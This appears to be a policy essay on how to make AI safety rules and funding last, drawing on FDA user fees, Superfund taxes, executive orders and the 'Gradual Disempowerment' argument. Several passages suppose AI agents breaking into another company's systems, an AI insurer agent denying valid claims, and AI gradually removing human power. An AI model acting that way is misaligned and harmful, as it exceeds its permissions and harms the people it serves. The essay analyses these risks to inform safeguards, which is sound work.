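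Laws that follow a crisis also become easier to attack as the crisis recedes. Patashnik and Zelizer suggest that after ten good years on the stock market, opponents could dismiss the 2010 financial rules as a response to a long-ago crash. A law that passed because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would face the same argument after ten years without a similar break-in.

If lawmakers can make only some measures permanent, Patashnik would put expiry dates on the ones with strong constituencies, because those groups will force a renewal. Measures with scattered beneficiaries need to be permanent, or at least to last a decade. An expiry date on a rule against catastrophic AI risk would therefore be more dangerous than one on a subsidy for auditors.

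Policy feedback theory explains the past better than it predicts the future, and Patashnik and Zelizer stress that feedback depends on circumstances. The theory also gives no way to judge whether a policy deserves to last. For example, a large enough auditing industry could defend a yearly audit that no longer found any problems.

### Benefits before costs

*Winning coalitions for climate policy*, a 2015 paper by Jonas Meckling and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to the order in which governments act. A carbon tax immediately hurts well-organised polluters, while its benefits are spread over everyone. Subsidies for clean energy create companies and investors that gain from climate policy, and those companies can then help pass the tax. Grist's *Want a global carbon price* summarises the advice as starting with industrial policy at home before international diplomacy.

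The United States has tried this with less success than Meckling and colleagues might have hoped. According to the Roosevelt Institute (2025), American policymakers largely gave up on carbon pricing after failing to adopt it in 2009 and turned to investment, including the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. That law gave clean-energy companies large tax credits, but less than three years later, in July 2025, a Republican Congress ended many of those credits early. The companies had benefits to defend, but one party had passed the law alone, and it was still in its most vulnerable years.

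For AI, the equivalent would be to subsidize auditors, secure computing and independent testing before requiring developers to buy them. California's 2026 laws, which give auditors official standing but leave developers free to ignore them, could be a first step. One risk is that the subsidies never lead to requirements. Another is that building a constituency for safety spending takes years, and the most dangerous models may arrive sooner.

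### Drug companies that came to want their regulator

American companies can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed it. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* reports that budget officials began proposing in the 1950s that companies pay for these reviews, and that the industry and the agency resisted for three decades. The agency argued that the public should pay because reviews mainly protected the public. In the 1960s John Gardner, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the FDA, called the fees a regressive tax on food and drugs, because companies would pass them on to poor and old customers. The agency also had little to gain, since under 1959 rules any fees would have gone to the Treasury.

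By the end of the 1980s, the FDA's slow drug reviews had become a matter of life and death for people with AIDS. Third Way's *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations* describes how activists who had demanded faster approvals then pressed for more funding for the agency. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet review deadlines.

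FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) shows how the funding changed. The dollar amounts below for fees and taxpayer funding are calculated from its percentages.

| Year | Total cost of drug review | Company fees | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $135 million | 7%, about $9 million | about $126 million |
| 2024 | $1.78 billion | 78%, about $1.39 billion | about $390 million |

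In the 2025 financial year, drug companies paid $4.3 million for each application with clinical data and about $404,000 for each annual programme fee. These fees are small for a successful drug. For a drug that brings in $1 billion a year, approval two months earlier is worth about $167 million in sales, nearly 40 times the application fee.

The FDA's fees expire every five years, and Congress renewed them in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, warns that the FDA will lose its authority to collect fees after 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews them again. AZBio's *FDA Takes The Next Step In The PDUFA VIII Process* (2026) reports that BIO helped negotiate the new terms and urged Congress in August to pass them on time. The industry had fought fees for decades, but it now lobbies to keep paying them because it gets faster decisions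 in return.

### What the fees may cost in independence

The FDA also depends on the companies. Every five years, the agency negotiates privately with the industry over how to use the money. It holds separate meetings for the public, but *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) found that 45 of the 54 attendees it examined in the latest round had ties to drug companies. These ties don't prove that anyone spoke for a company, since patient groups often accept company money and have their own reasons to want faster approvals.

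The official who led an earlier negotiation said the fees should benefit those who pay them "in a way that exceeds the benefit to the general public", according to POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*. Congress is reluctant to delay the bills that renew the fees, so these bills also include other changes to drug regulation. Most of those changes have favoured industry, for example by lowering standards of evidence or shortening reviews. Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach suggest in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* that the agency's reliance on fees may give companies an advantage in obtaining such changes.

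The FDA reviewed drugs less thoroughly when it approved them just before a deadline, according to research by Carpenter and colleagues cited in *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion*. The article argues that a regulator's funding should never depend on meeting performance targets. A rushed reviewer of a frontier model would also be tempted to do a less thorough review, and the model might be much harder to withdraw than a drug.

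Company money can also make the government less willing to spend public money. The 1992 law sets conditions meant to ensure that fees add to taxpayers' money rather than replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) shows that taxpayers' funding for all the agency's work on human drugs was $689 million in 2021 and $685 million in 2026, without adjusting for inflation. Fees for the same work rose from $1.31 billion to $1.81 billion. The administration's request for 2027 would cut taxpayers' funding to $632 million.

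None of this shows that patients would be better off without the fees. Slow reviews also kill people, and Congress might never have paid for the extra staff itself. The case against the system is mostly about who takes part in the negotiations, and Congress could change that while keeping the fees.

### The pollution tax that lapsed for 26 years

In 1980 Congress created Superfund, a programme to clean up land contaminated with hazardous waste, and paid for much of it with taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals. A 1986 law enlarged the programme and added a small tax on large companies' income. All three taxes expired on 31 December 1995. Republicans had just taken control of Congress, and their leaders wouldn't renew the taxes without changes to the rules on who was liable for old pollution.

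Little changed at first. Clean-ups continued, and the trust fund still held about $4.7 billion at the start of the 1997 financial year. By the end of 2003 it had almost run out, and taxpayers were paying for most of what the companies had once paid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2015 that yearly funding had fallen from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. The number of sites where building work finished each year fell by 84%, though some of that fall was due to harder sites rather than lost money.

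Congress restored the chemical taxes from July 2022 at double their old rates, and they expire again at the end of 2031. It restored the oil tax from January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, adjusted for inflation and with no expiry date. The old rate of 9.7 cents would have been nearly 19 cents in 2022 money. Both taxes came back in much larger bills for which lawmakers needed revenue. People living near polluted sites had wanted the money for a quarter of a century but couldn't get it.

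The oil companies that paid the tax got no benefit from it that they would have missed. A third kind of charge can last without the support of the companies that pay it, because it needs no renewal. Tobacco companies have paid such a fee since 2009, and it funds the FDA's entire tobacco programme.

| Charge | What payers get | Expiry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-review fees | Faster decisions | Every five years | Six renewals, with terms negotiated by industry |
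| Superfund taxes | Nothing directly | 1995 | No tax for over 26 years |
| Tobacco fees | Nothing they want | None | Stable, but almost no growth |

The tobacco programme received $682 million in 2021 and $688 million in 2026, so inflation has steadily reduced what it can buy. Secure funding didn't protect its staff from the administration, which removed the director and laid off many employees in April 2025. Even so, a permanent charge is probably the safest choice when those who pay it want it to lapse, provided it rises with prices or with the size of the regulated industry.

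### Orders, statutes and the power to enforce them

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so without a vote in Congress, which repealing a statute would have required.

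| Measure | Main duties on large developers | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Report large training runs and test results | The president alone |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days | State legislature, or Congress through pre-emption |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | State legislature, or Congress through pre-emption |
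| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year | State legislature, or Congress through pre-emption |
| EU AI Act, enforcement of rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Document models, and assess and reduce severe risks | EU governments and Parliament, on a proposal from the Commission |

The European law has the strongest penalties. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. But a large penalty also gives a company more reason to lobby for changes to the law, and the threat of fines will gradually lose its effect if the Commission never imposes any.

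Illinois's audit requirement is the duty most likely to build its own constituency, because auditors will earn money from it every year. But they can't depend on that income until it starts in 2028, and Congress could override the law before then. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to organise. Patashnik's account suggests an earlier start would be better, perhaps with a simpler audit of two or three safeguards.

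Legislatures can also cut back a law without eliminating it, as Colorado's did with its AI Act before the act's main duties took effect. A reporting law does little if nobody in the office that receives the reports can understand them.

### What two governments spend on testing

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests frontier models, and neither can order a developer to do anything. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. It tests models, often before release and with the developers' agreement. It also does its own research and advises ministers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works on standards and tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and about the same for 2026.

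Britain spends more than eight times as much as the United States, with an economy about an eighth the size. The American budget would pay for about two days of the FDA's drug reviews. Congress also sets that budget each year, while the centre's work grows with the industry. If developers' spending on training doubled every year and the centre's budget stayed the same, after two years the budget would be a quarter of its present size relative to that spending.

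The American centre survived the revocation of the order that had shaped its early work. The new administration changed its name and gave it a mission closer to national security and competitiveness. In the statistics Patashnik cites, it would probably count as a programme that survived but changed substantially. Agencies' and companies' use of its tests may have helped it survive, but so may its very small cost. Either institute would be harder to close if banks, hospitals and the armed forces relied on its results when deciding which models to buy.

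### Who would defend each source of money

Safety funding set as a fixed share of a company's budget has the weakest defenders. The staff it pays for want it to continue, but they work for the executives who can cut it. No one outside OpenAI could enforce its promise of computing power for safety, and the people best placed to object resigned. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause in the same way. A legal minimum would add an outside enforcer, but companies could still meet it by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

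A levy on developers raises money that no single company controls. If frontier developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, a charge of 0.1% would raise $200 million a year, 20 times the American centre's budget, and would add 2 cents to a $20 subscription. The researchers and officials it paid for would defend it, but developers would do so only if they got something in return, as drug companies do. That requires mandatory review, because a developer that dislikes the fee can decline a voluntary test.

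Copying the drug fees therefore means adopting compulsory approval too, which is a much bigger political demand than a levy. A government without approval powers would do better to copy the tobacco fee, make it permanent and tie it to revenue. The legislature should set the rate, so that the payers don't get regular chances to bargain over what the regulator does with their money.

Mandatory audits would create a profession with clients, training courses and a trade association. Auditors would oppose repeal, but they might not oppose a move to cheaper, less thorough audits, which companies would prefer to buy and auditors could perform in larger numbers. If the regulator assigned auditors, audit firms would lose most of their reason to be lenient with clients.

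*Liability* needs no yearly budget, and injured people and their lawyers defend it fiercely. Superfund's liability rules stayed in force after its taxes expired, and polluters kept paying for many clean-ups during the years without a trust fund. But lawsuits pay for damage after it happens, and developers will ask for caps and exemptions like those the first version of SB 813 would have given them.

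A permanent levy and regulator-assigned audits look like the best combination, with liability as a backstop. A levy lacks organised defenders, and auditors would fill that role. The levy could also pay for start-ups' audits, which would remove one of the better arguments for repeal.

### Whether people will keep the power to insist

All of these designs rely on voters, workers, auditors or courts with enough power to defend them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly remove that power even if every AI system does what its operator asks. The argument depends on all six of its claims, so it is only as strong as the weakest one.

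Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people things they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep these systems responsive partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without them. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. A government needs people's taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

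Being needed has never been enough to protect workers. Slave economies depended completely on people they treated appallingly. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates today, foreigners do most of the work and have few political rights, while citizens, whose labour matters less, receive generous benefits. Workers are protected when they can withhold something, and their ability to do so depends on unions, borders and law as well as on demand for labour.

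The next claim is that people will lose influence as AI takes over their work. Suppose a government collects $1 trillion a year, 60% of it from taxes on wages, and is considering a policy that would earn it $30 billion at workers' expense. A one-month general strike would cost it $50 billion in lost taxes on wages, so the threat of a strike should deter it. If only 10% of its revenue came from wages, the same strike would cost it about $8 billion, and it could ignore the threat.

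Keeping people involved, like human review, also becomes relatively more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't, and governments to feel the same pressure from rival states. So the people who might defend human control would lose bargaining power while that control became more expensive to provide.

Kulveit and colleagues then claim that AI will follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. An insurer can already profit by refusing valid claims from customers who won't contest the decision. An AI agent might identify those customers far better than a clerk could, and there would be no clerk to feel ashamed and object. The claim is plausible for any harm that a company's accounts leave out, but laws and lawsuits can change the incentives, and regulators can use AI too.

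The harm could also spread between systems, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Some remedies would only move the problem. For example, if a state taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, it would no longer depend on the people it supported.

The last claim, that all this would probably leave humanity permanently unable to command resources or influence events, has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms and historical parallels but don't estimate how likely each step is. A reader who gave each of the four later claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it held, would give the conclusion a 41% chance, which would still be an enormous risk. A reader who chose 50% each time would get 6%.

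Votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, and pensioners are good evidence of this. Most have stopped working, yet few politicians dare to cut their benefits. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Andrea Campbell showing that Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn old people into the country's most politically active age group, so the payment itself gave them power. But working people run the elections in which pensioners vote, and a ruler who cancelled an election would need soldiers and officials to obey. If AI did those jobs, votes would offer less protection.

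People could live on dividends from shares in AI companies instead of wages. At present this would protect relatively few people, because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of all household-held shares. A public fund that owned shares for everyone would protect more people, and taxes on AI profits could pay for it. Either way, people would depend on courts and police to enforce their claims. The law could reserve certain jobs for people, such as judges, senior officials and anyone who can order the use of force. This would preserve people's ability to refuse where it matters most, and it would cost much less than having a person read every insurance claim.

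Countries that live on oil money are the closest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which depend more on oil and similar revenue than on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax and receive extensive benefits, but they could do little to stop the emir when he suspended the elected parliament in May 2024. Norway has also earned a lot of money from oil, yet it remains one of the world's most secure democracies. It had universal suffrage, strong unions and independent courts decades before it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

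Neither country is a perfect comparison, since both still need people to staff their armies and ministries. But Norway's experience suggests that institutions can hold if they are strong before the money arrives. That is a reason to write levies, audits and reserved powers into law while companies still need workers and governments still need the taxes those workers pay. These laws may become harder to keep as AI gets cheaper, because human approvers will make up more of a company's costs, and the companies that would save the most by removing them may also have the most money to spend on changing the law.
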